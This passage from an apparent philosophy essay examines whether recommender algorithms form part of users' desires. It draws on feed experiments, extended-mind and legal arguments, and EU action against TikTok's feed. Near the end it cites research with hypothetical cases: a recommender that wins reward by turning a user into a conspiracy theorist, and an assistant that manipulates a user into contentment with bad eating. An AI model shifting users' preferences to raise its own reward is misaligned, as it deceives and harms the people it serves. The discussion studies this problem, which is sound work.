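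Gauthier and colleagues report that people who deactivated Facebook in 2018 became less politically polarized. Deactivation during the 2020 election lowered self-reported net votes for Trump, though the result missed the preset significance threshold. Some political attitudes may therefore depend on continued exposure to content. But people who leave Facebook also lose their friends' posts and gain free time, so the experiments can't show what removing the ranking alone would do.

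According to the University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, opinions on current issues may shift more quickly than political identities, which may take longer than several weeks to change. The same could be true of tastes. A feed might give Nora a passing enthusiasm for Korean cinema in a month, but a lasting love of it only after several years.

### A week of altered feeds

Reordering the posts in a feed, rather than switching the feed off, can also change what people feel. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) reordered posts on X with a browser extension, so they didn't need the platform's help. An earlier version, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), gives the details.

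The 1,256 participants were American Democrats and Republicans who used X during the 2024 presidential campaign. A language model scored the political posts in their feeds for eight signs of hostility to the other party or to democratic norms, such as support for political violence, and a post counted as hostile if it showed at least four. Participants used X as usual for three days before seven days of reranking. In one experiment, with 727 people, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feeds of a randomly chosen group. In the other, with 529, it added hostile posts to the feeds of a randomly chosen group.

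The day after the study ended, participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Those who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than their comparison group, and those who had seen more were 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to roughly three years' rise in partisan animosity in the United States. Most participants said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience, so they probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

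The effect outlasted the week of reranking by about a day, so it wasn't just a feeling people had while the posts were on the screen. Piccardi and colleagues didn't follow people any further, so there is little evidence of how long the change would last.

Piccardi and colleagues infer that the effects on anger and sadness, by contrast, were probably short-lived. In short surveys that appeared inside the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts were about 5 points less angry on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more were about 5 points angrier. Sadness changed in the same directions by about 4 points. Neither emotion differed significantly in the final survey.

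The two surveys measured different things, so they don't establish that the anger depended on the feed and the coldness didn't. The one in the feed asked how angry people felt at that moment, while the final one asked how often they had felt various emotions on social media over the past week. The final survey doesn't show whether their anger ended when they closed X. Even if it did, that wouldn't make the feed part of the anger, because anger at a post is a reaction to it and often fades when people stop looking. Nora's nine o'clock wish might also fade when the thumbnails disappear, even if they were never part of it.

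### When the menu changes

These experiments on X altered or replaced people's own feeds. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) instead built a site that resembled YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 people in all. In the first three, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose each next video from four suggestions, watching up to five videos in total. For some participants, three of the four suggestions took the same side as the video they had just seen, while for the others the suggestions were evenly split. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average.

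The slanted suggestions changed what people watched. The share of liberal videos that liberals chose was 6 percentage points higher with slanted suggestions than with balanced ones, and the share that conservatives chose was 12 points lower. But opinions on the two issues hardly changed. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), the only significant effects were shifts of 0.03 among conservatives and 0.05 among moderates whose first video was conservative, both in the third experiment. The experiments were large enough to reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04. In the fourth experiment, Liu and colleagues assigned some people a sequence of increasingly extreme videos and again reported minimal changes in attitude.

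The result about viewing choices matters more for Nora's case than the result about opinions. Liu and colleagues calculate that someone who clicked at random would have watched about 12 percentage points more videos from the favoured side, because the slanted system offered more of them. Participants' choices shifted no more than that. If Nora's app doubles the number of thrillers on her home page, she may watch more thrillers without wanting them any more than before.

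Liberal and conservative participants chose videos from their own side about 4 to 5 percentage points more often than they would have by chance, whichever system they used.

Liu and colleagues measured attitudes immediately after the session, so they did not test the effects of long exposure or whether any effects last after exposure ends. They describe a longer experiment by Haroon and others, with more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users, in which nudges led people to watch more balanced news but had no detectable effect on their attitudes.

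### Bots that start with someone else's history

When someone watches one far-right video after another on YouTube, an observer can't tell how much of this is due to the viewer and how much to the recommender. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues tried to separate the two with automated accounts that copied real people in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube’s recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2024).

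Hosseinmardi and colleagues took sequences of 120 videos from the browsing records of a large American panel. For each sequence, four bots watched the first 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same evidence about all of them. One bot then watched the person's remaining 60 videos. The other three followed YouTube's recommendations, with one always taking the top sidebar suggestion, one picking at random from the sidebar, and one picking at random from the home page. The researchers interpret the difference between the first bot's viewing and the others' as the user's own preference.

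They did this for 125 users, 93 of them from a group that watched a lot of far-right videos. On average, the bots that followed YouTube's suggestions watched less partisan videos than the bots that followed the real person. In regressions, the baseline gap ranged from 0.016 to 0.047, depending on the bot's rule, on a scale where one standard deviation is 0.08. The gap was largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right content. It was also larger when the first 60 videos ended in a burst of such content, which suggests that a burst reflects a change in the person's interests more than an overreaction by the algorithm.

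This is good evidence that YouTube wasn't steadily pushing such users towards the extremes at the time, but weaker evidence about where their preferences came from. The bots copied the histories of people who had already been using YouTube, and some of what those people watched may have come from its suggestions. In the proportional loop, Nora's interest and the app's estimate both settle at 0.55. A bot that took over her account at that point and followed the app would watch about what she watches, so the measured gap would be close to zero. Yet Nora has a preference, and part of it came from the app's first guess. The bots measure how far a user's choices depart from YouTube's suggestions from a certain day onwards, regardless of what shaped those choices earlier.

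The experiments apply only to YouTube after it changed its algorithm in 2019, and only to viewing on desktop computers. The bots also packed several months of viewing into two or three days.

### How quickly YouTube forgets

A bot has no wants that could change, so it is useful for studying the profile by itself. In a second experiment, Hosseinmardi and colleagues had bots follow a far-right viewer's history and then switch to a moderate viewer's history. About 30 videos after the switch, far-right videos had almost disappeared from the sidebar, whether the bot had watched 30 or 120 videos in the far-right phase. The home page also became moderate on average after about 30 videos, but it still showed a few far-right videos 90 videos after the switch, and it changed more slowly for bots with the longer far-right history.

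The profile can therefore outlast a change of mind. If Nora tires of thrillers over a weekend, her home page may keep showing them for weeks. On the strong form of the joint-constitution view, part of her old want might survive in the app after she sincerely says it is gone. A defender could compare her to an ex-smoker who still has cravings, but the ex-smoker feels those cravings, whereas Nora would just find the suggestions out of date.

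A profile can also disappear while its owner stays the same. Hosseinmardi and colleagues cleared their bots' watch histories between experiments, which reset the recommendations to roughly what someone would see in a private browser window. Someone who did this to her own account would erase the platform's record of what she likes, but she could immediately search for the same videos again. If she did, her want would have outlasted the record. If she didn't, we would need to know whether she had stopped wanting the videos or had just forgotten their titles.

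### Wanting a film and expecting to enjoy it

That last question arises whenever a recommendation changes what someone chooses. A forecast of rain may make someone want an umbrella, but only by changing what she believes about the weather, since she already wanted to stay dry. Similarly, a recommendation might make Nora want to see a particular film because she already wanted something tense and now expects this film to be tense. Or it might change her more deeply, so that she begins to care about tension, or about Korean films.

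Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations*, studied the first possibility in a field experiment on MovieLens, the film site whose members predicted their own ratings so well. Recommending a film might lead someone to watch it by making her aware of it or by giving her information about how well it would suit her, and they wanted to know how much each effect matters.

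The researchers randomised which films the site recommended and compared these with control films that it didn't recommend. According to the experiment's registration (Aridor, 2021), this comparison holds each person's tastes fixed. The researchers also asked members what they believed about films they hadn't seen. *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2024) presents this method as a way to study how recommendations influence choices.

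*The Economics of Recommender Systems* (2022), an earlier version of the paper, reports that recommendations increased viewing by more than exposure alone could explain. Recommendations changed members' beliefs about the films, and those beliefs explained what members watched. Recommendations also reduced uncertainty about the films members were least sure of and prompted them to find out more. The later version adds that information mattered more than awareness, particularly for less experienced consumers.

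This supports the umbrella explanation, because it makes sense for information to matter most to people who know least about films. If the recommendations had worked mainly by creating new tastes, there would be no obvious reason for their effect to depend on beliefs about particular films.

But the design can't rule out a change in taste. If recommending ten Korean thrillers made Nora keener on all Korean thrillers, she would also become keener on those among the control films, and comparing recommended films with control films would miss the gain they shared. Holding tastes fixed is the right approach for measuring what people learn from a recommendation. To find out whether tastes change, researchers would also need a group of people who received no such recommendations.

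If the app's predictions affect Nora mainly by giving her information about what she would enjoy, the best candidate for an extended state would be her belief that a film will suit her, not her desire to see it. But the experiment suggests that people use this information to form their own beliefs, which they can then report to a researcher.

### An experiment on thrillers

None of these researchers used a recommender system to give people a new taste, then removed the system and checked whether the taste remained. They also didn't measure how much people wanted a kind of film separately from how much they expected to enjoy it, though an experiment could do both.

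Suppose researchers recruit people who have hardly ever watched a Korean film and give them a new streaming app for three months. For half of them, the app responds to their own viewing. Each of the others sees a recording of the pages shown to a partner in the first half, as Mina saw Nora's. The app shows both halves the same films, but only the first half is in a feedback loop.

Every few weeks, participants predict how much they would enjoy films they haven't seen. The researchers then offer each person pairs of films that she expects to enjoy equally, one of them a Korean thriller. If she chooses the thriller more often over time, expected enjoyment can't be the reason, and she has probably come to want thrillers for something else about them.

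After three months, the researchers randomly divide the participants again. One group keeps the app as it was. Another loses the personalised ranking but keeps its saved titles, and a third loses the ranking, the saved titles and the profile. All participants choose between more pairs of films on a different site that day, the next day and three months later, and report whether they have looked for Korean films elsewhere.

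If people who lost everything still chose thrillers as often as those who lost nothing, the strong form would be false for their tastes. If only the people who kept their saved titles continued to watch thrillers, the list would have sustained the habit, as the followed accounts may have done on X.

If the taste collapsed in everyone who lost the profile, the researchers would need to find out whether these people had lost a prompt or part of the want itself. They could show some of them a stranger's list of well-known Korean thrillers and others the personalised row they used to have. If the stranger's list revived the taste just as well, the participants had stayed ready to want thrillers and needed only a prompt. If only the old row revived it, something specific about what they liked had existed only in the profile. A defender of the external-cause view could still call the row an unusually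 good prompt, but the strong form would have evidence it now lacks.

Comparing the two halves would test the modest form. Peters's argument depends on the app's responsiveness, so people whose app responded to them should settle on what they like sooner, or predict their own ratings better, than people who saw a recording of the same pages. If they didn't, the feedback loop would have helped them work out what they wanted only through the films it showed them.

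The strong form's oddest prediction, which arose with the two Noras, is that erasing someone's profile overnight may change what she wants before she next opens the app. No version of the experiment could test this. Erasing the profile doesn't affect her brain, so nothing she says or does before she opens the app could reveal the change.

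## What each view implies for control and responsibility

No experiment could show whether erasing Nora's profile overnight changes what she wants, but a court might still have to decide whether the company was entitled to erase it. On the external-cause view, the company has deleted some records about her, whereas on the joint-constitution view it may have damaged her mind. Peters thinks this difference matters in practice.

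### Assault, ownership and privacy

Some people with Alzheimer's disease label the objects in their flats to make up for their failing memories. Removing the labels would make these people worse at remembering and would wrong them, even without physical contact. Peters combines this example with an argument by the philosophers Carter and Palermos. They draw on a principle from legal and ethical theory that intentionally harming the part of a person responsible for her mental faculties is a personal assault, unless she consents or there is an overriding reason, such as protecting others. If a device can be such a part, deliberately compromising it can be an assault on its user.

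Peters applies this to recommenders. Websites often adjust their algorithms to increase sales, and the new recommendations may not be in the user's financial interest. If the algorithm is part of how Nora works out what she wants, some of these adjustments could count as assaults on her.

The principle covers only intentional harm, and an engineer who changes a weight to improve retention may not intend any. Most retraining probably harms nobody. The company could also say that Nora consented when she accepted its terms, though hardly anyone would consider that enough consent for brain surgery. The principle would apply most clearly to an operator that knowingly made its app worse at finding what she wanted in order to sell her something else.

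The labels also don't favour the joint-constitution view as much as Peters suggests. He cites Heersmink's claim that an object deserves more moral protection the more someone's thinking depends on it and is integrated with it. But stealing a blind man's cane is wrong because he needs it, whether or not it is part of him. The same reasoning applies to the labels and to an app that someone relies on.

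Peters's argument about ownership comes from John Locke, who held that people can acquire property by working on it, as a farmer does with land. Users put a great deal of themselves into a recommender, so Peters suggests that some ownership and control should shift to them. However, the engineers worked on it too, and more deliberately than Nora did by watching television. Locke's theory gives her a better claim to her viewing history than to the ranking model. The theory works equally well on the external-cause view, since a farmer can own a field that isn't part of him.

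On privacy, Peters draws on the philosopher Michael Lynch, who says that people have access to their own thoughts "from the inside" and can at least sometimes control what others know about them. If Nora's search takes place partly in the app, a company that inspects the app's records is observing part of her thinking, and she is less free to think in private. Lynch's point about control fits her case well, but his point about inside access doesn't, because she has no such access to the model's estimates. And reading someone's diary invades their privacy even if the diary isn't part of their mind.

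### The company's mind

The other half of Peters's argument concerns the operator. Many algorithms revise their own rules as they learn, so a company can say that a harmful fault developed without its knowledge. It is then hard to blame anyone under the law, because liability requires a harmful act, and algorithms are not people who can act.

The legal scholar Diamantis, whose work Peters reports, points out that the law already treats corporations as people who act through their employees, because corporations control and benefit from their employees' work. He proposes treating an algorithm the same way if a corporation has a high degree of control over it and claims much of what it produces. He also argues that a corporation's mind can extend into its algorithms. His conditions for this resemble those for Otto's notebook, but he also requires that the corporation benefit from using the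 information.

Peters thinks his own requirement of a feedback loop strengthens this proposal, since he believes operators and their algorithms meet it. If the algorithm is part of the company's thinking, the company itself does whatever harm the algorithm does.

Diamantis's proposal about control and benefit doesn't require an extended mind, since an employer can be responsible for a delivery driver's accident without sharing the driver's thoughts. The extended-mind claim would matter where liability depends on what a company knew. Suppose an app's data contain evidence that sad videos keep depressed users watching, but no employee has looked at it. On Diamantis's account, the company might still know this. On the external-cause view, a court would have to ask whether someone at the company should have looked.

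### One algorithm in two minds

If Peters is right that Nora's mind and the company's can share a ranking model, the model has to serve two different aims. Nora wants to watch something tense and get to bed early, while the company wants her to keep watching.

When the company changes the ranking at midnight, it may be assaulting Nora, but it is also changing its own mind, which people are normally free to do. When Nora clears her viewing history, she takes charge of her own thinking but also erases some of the company's. The privacy argument has the same problem, because a company that reads her profile is both intruding on her thoughts and examining its own. Peters mentions that Amazon rents out its recommendation technology to other businesses, so a third party's mind might be involved too.

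If the company needed consent from everyone whose mind includes the model, any one of its millions of users could block the repair of a fault unless the company claimed an overriding reason each time. Giving Nora control of her history and instructions and making the company responsible for the model would be more practical. A court could also decide that a human's mind deserves more protection than a corporation's.

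Both solutions seem sensible, but neither follows from the claim that minds extend into algorithms. They rest on ordinary judgements about who is more vulnerable and who has more power, which a defender of the external-cause view can also make. Peters acknowledges that other people currently own and manage the algorithms. He argues only that control should shift towards users, without saying how far.

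### Whether the benefits support the view

Peters counts these benefits in favour of his view, but they don't show that it is true, and some of them are uncertain. He thinks people who regard an algorithm as part of themselves will worry more about what others do to it, but they might instead trust it more.

Peters's best reply is that usefulness can reasonably settle how we describe something when the evidence can't. For example, the equations for Nora's feedback loop didn't determine whether she and the app had a shared want. The law calls corporations persons because this is useful, without first deciding whether they have minds. But lawmakers who think wants are entirely in the head could adopt such a convention too, and punish tampering with a recommender as severely as assault simply because of the harm it does.

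On the external-cause view, existing kinds of law can also protect users. Drugging someone's drink is a serious crime even though the drug was never part of the victim, and a manufacturer can be liable for faulty brakes. Laws on manipulation, privacy and product safety can also apply to a feed. A defender of joint constitution can answer that an assault wrongs a person even if it causes no lasting injury, so the idea of assault might cover a change that interfered with how Nora makes up her mind without harming her health or finances. A good law on manipulation could also cover this, though it would need to define manipulation.

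Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, suggest that manipulation is an external party deliberately changing someone's preferences without permission, even if the person knows about it. This definition may be a problem for joint constitution. If the feed is part of Nora, the company might say that no external party changed her preferences because she changed them herself.

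The company would be wrong to defend itself by saying that the algorithm is part of Nora, because the company is external to her even if the algorithm isn't. A surgeon who secretly alters a patient's brain can't excuse it by saying that the brain is the patient's own. This reply works well when an engineer changes the algorithm at a particular time, but less well if the app was already designed for retention when Nora installed it and the company hasn't changed it since. In that case, the combined system of Nora and the algorithm has no earlier, undamaged state to compare with its current one. On the external-cause view, we can at least ask how Nora would have fared without the app.

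The assault argument also conflicts with part of Peters's case for joint constitution. To hold the operator responsible, a court has to separate what the operator did from what Nora did, but Peters relied on Palermos's claim that nobody can cleanly separate the two.

### European law on recommenders

Mbioh notes that the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) obliges platforms to let users opt out of personalised recommendations. On the external-cause view, a user who opts out removes an outside influence, while on the joint-constitution view she stops using part of her own thinking, as Otto would if he put his notebook in a drawer. Both views can support her right to choose. But opting out wouldn't by itself let Nora keep her Korean thrillers and lose only the pressure to watch them until one in the morning.

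The European Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest platforms, went beyond such choices in February 2026, when it announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design breaches the Act. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, reports the Commission's view that endless scrolling could put people into "autopilot mode", and TikTok's reply that the findings are "categorically false and entirely meritless".

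According to Help Net Security's *TikTok under EU pressure to change its addictive algorithm* (2026), the Commission thought users could too easily dismiss TikTok's screen-time tools. It suggested phasing out infinite scroll, adding breaks at night and changing the recommender. A final decision against TikTok could bring a fine of up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. Jacobs, in *Europe is coming after infinite scroll*, notes that Facebook and Instagram were already under a parallel investigation, and that the case against X took more than a year to move from initial findings to a formal ruling.

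Further findings on the protection of minors followed in July. On 6 November, in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, the European Commission (2026) objected to the feedback loop itself. It said that the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it TikTok recommends, and that this can be harmful when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. This finding is also preliminary.

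The November case concerns harm that can come from cumulative exposure, even if no single video is illegal or against TikTok's rules, as Isola (2026) explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* The DSA requires platforms to assess whether their recommenders create such risks and to take effective measures against them. TikTok relies mainly on "dispersion" models, which break up runs of similar videos, but Isola notes that TikTok doesn't say how much repetition these models allow. TikTok supports its claim to have reduced the risk partly with figures on the videos it has removed. Dispersion applies to videos it leaves up, so these figures can't show whether someone is still getting a fifth sad video in a row. Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, argues that safer design will require binding rules, not quick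 fixes.

The Commission describes these cases in causal terms. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the DSA makes platforms responsible for "the effects they can have on their users". But a regulator can examine the whole feedback loop between users and a recommender system without deciding whether the system partly constitutes users' preferences. *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under the DSA* (Isola, 2026) describes addictive design as a property of an entire service, whose interface features, user data and algorithms together keep people using it.

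### Agency as a possession

Mbioh published his criticism of these laws before the Commission's findings. In his reading, European and British law consistently treats agency as something an individual possesses. Under data-protection law, people are asked to consent to the use of their data and can object or request erasure. Britain's Online Safety Act gives them filters, and the EU's AI Act bans subliminal techniques that would interfere with their choices. He says even the special rules for children fit this pattern, because they treat children as temporary exceptions who will grow into full autonomy.

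As a result, in Mbioh's view, the law addresses deception and the targeting of vulnerable groups but not a recommender's ordinary power to direct people. He worries most about users who are grieving, isolated or mentally ill. For example, someone wondering whether to stop taking antidepressants might see sound medical advice in her feed, or a series of influencers selling herbal remedies. Telling her how the algorithm works wouldn't help much, because there is no fixed rule to disclose and the effect arises from her interaction with the platform.

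The November findings weaken this criticism. They concern lawful videos and involve no deception, and the Commission attributes the harm to how recommendations respond to behaviour. Mbioh discusses the DSA's risk-assessment duties mainly as rules about illegal content, but the Commission is applying them more widely. His point about exceptions has held up better, because the Commission still emphasises minors and vulnerable adults. According to Computer Weekly's *European Commission*, a news report on the February finding, Virkkunen said that minors "don't have the same tools" to avoid compulsive behaviour, which suggests that other people have those tools.

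Mbioh asks for law based on relational agency, which belongs to neither user nor platform, but says he has no definitive answers about what such law would require. It would still have to specify who is fined. The existing law fines the operator, which controls the design.

### Systems that change what satisfies people

An operator accused of harming its users may answer that they are satisfied. But if the system has changed what satisfies them, it is unclear how much this proves. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study the problem mathematically. Engineers usually give an AI system a fixed reward function, a rule that scores each outcome. In this model, the score also depends on the person's state of mind, θ, which the system's actions can change. If R is the reward and each step is scored by the person as she is at that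 moment, the system maximises

R(step 1, judged by θ₁) + R(step 2, judged by θ₂) + R(step 3, judged by θ₃) + …

In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. He rates the first showing at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later showing at +100. If doing nothing scores zero, the system breaks even after two steps and is 100 ahead after three. Over any period longer than two steps, the system scores highest by converting Bob and keeping him converted.

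Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for a person with two possible reward functions, where the system can switch her from one to the other but not back. A system that plans far enough ahead will make the switch if her best long-run average reward after it beats the best available without it by some margin. They argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning, which maximises total reward over many steps, effectively use this real-time standard because they count each click as the user makes it.

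They compare eight standards and find a fault in every one.

| Standard | Whose judgement counts | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person at each moment | Rewards making her easier to please |
| Final | The person at the end | Ignores all her earlier objections |
| Initial | The person at the start | Can lock in wants she would have outgrown |
| Natural shifts | The person as she would have become without the system | Gives up on helping her improve on that course |
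| Constrained real-time | The person at each moment, if her wants develop as they would have anyway | May leave the system almost nothing to do |
| Myopic | The person now, looking one step ahead | Can still reward clickbait |
| Privileged | One version of her, chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Unambiguous benefit | Every version she could become, none of which may do worse than without the system | Often allows only inaction |

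Judging by someone's initial wants can go badly, even though it may seem safe. Suppose Derek has always wanted to be a poet, and a system that follows this ambition encourages him to become one. If he then finds that he hates it, the system will keep encouraging him because it still goes by what he originally wanted.

Our verdict can also change if we change Bob's story but keep every number the same. If the system had introduced him to Korean cinema, which he expected to dislike and came to love, many people would be glad it did. We therefore can't tell from the mathematics alone which influences are legitimate. Carroll and colleagues use simple invented examples and assume that we know exactly how people's preferences change. They argue that this assumption makes the problem look worse, since the problem remains even with perfect information.

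Their definition of influence is also hard to apply. A system influences someone if her preferences develop differently from how they would have developed had it done nothing, but doing nothing is hard to define for a streaming app, which has to put something on the screen. The comparison at least makes sense on the external-cause view, since Nora's wants would still be complete without the app. On the strong form of the joint-constitution view, removing the app also removes part of the want we are trying to compare.

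### Asking people which changes they want

Ashton and Franklin object to designs that stop recommenders from changing people's tastes. One of the two dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, and such a design would hinder that change. They argue that a recommender should instead learn which preferences people want to have (their meta-preferences) and how they want their preferences to change. Many people are happy for study or experience to change their tastes but would object if a company did it without asking. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) similarly distinguishes permissible preference change from manipulation.

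A recommender could warn users about an item's likely effect before showing it, much as film classifications warn viewers about content. It could also show a user a preference it has inferred, such as a liking for 1970s musicals, and let her confirm or reject it. Ashton and Franklin think meta-preferences are a better guide because they are more stable. For example, a nearby burger restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy.

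To give such warnings, a recommender would have to predict how each item will change someone's preferences, and experimenters have had trouble even detecting such changes. Ashton and Franklin also admit that a recommender could change the meta-preferences and so obtain permission for everything else. Carroll and colleagues describe how this might happen. Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for junk food. The assistant, trained to maximise her future satisfaction, has learned that soothing her worries about her health pleases her more than encouraging her to eat vegetables. In the end she eats badly, feels no guilt and approves of what the assistant did.

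### Whose wants set the standard

On the external-cause view, we should judge Nora's app by her wants alone, including any that the app caused. But those wants may change. In September she might have been horrified to learn how she would be spending her evenings in December, and by December she might be perfectly content. The view doesn't settle whether we should judge the app by what she wanted in September or by what she wants in December.

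The modest form of the joint-constitution view has the same problem. But if the app is part of how Nora works out what she wants, we can also assess how well it helps her do so. She might enjoy every film it suggests, and the app might still help her poorly because it never gave her a chance to discover that she likes documentaries.

The strong form implies that the app is part of the standard by which we judge it. A high satisfaction score would then partly measure the app against itself. To avoid this, an evaluator would need to find a preference that the app does not help constitute, such as Nora's wish to be asleep by eleven.

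The Commission avoids the circularity by judging TikTok on its users' physical and mental well-being, which doesn't require deciding which of their wants are authentic. It still has to decide what is good for them, and some users will disagree.
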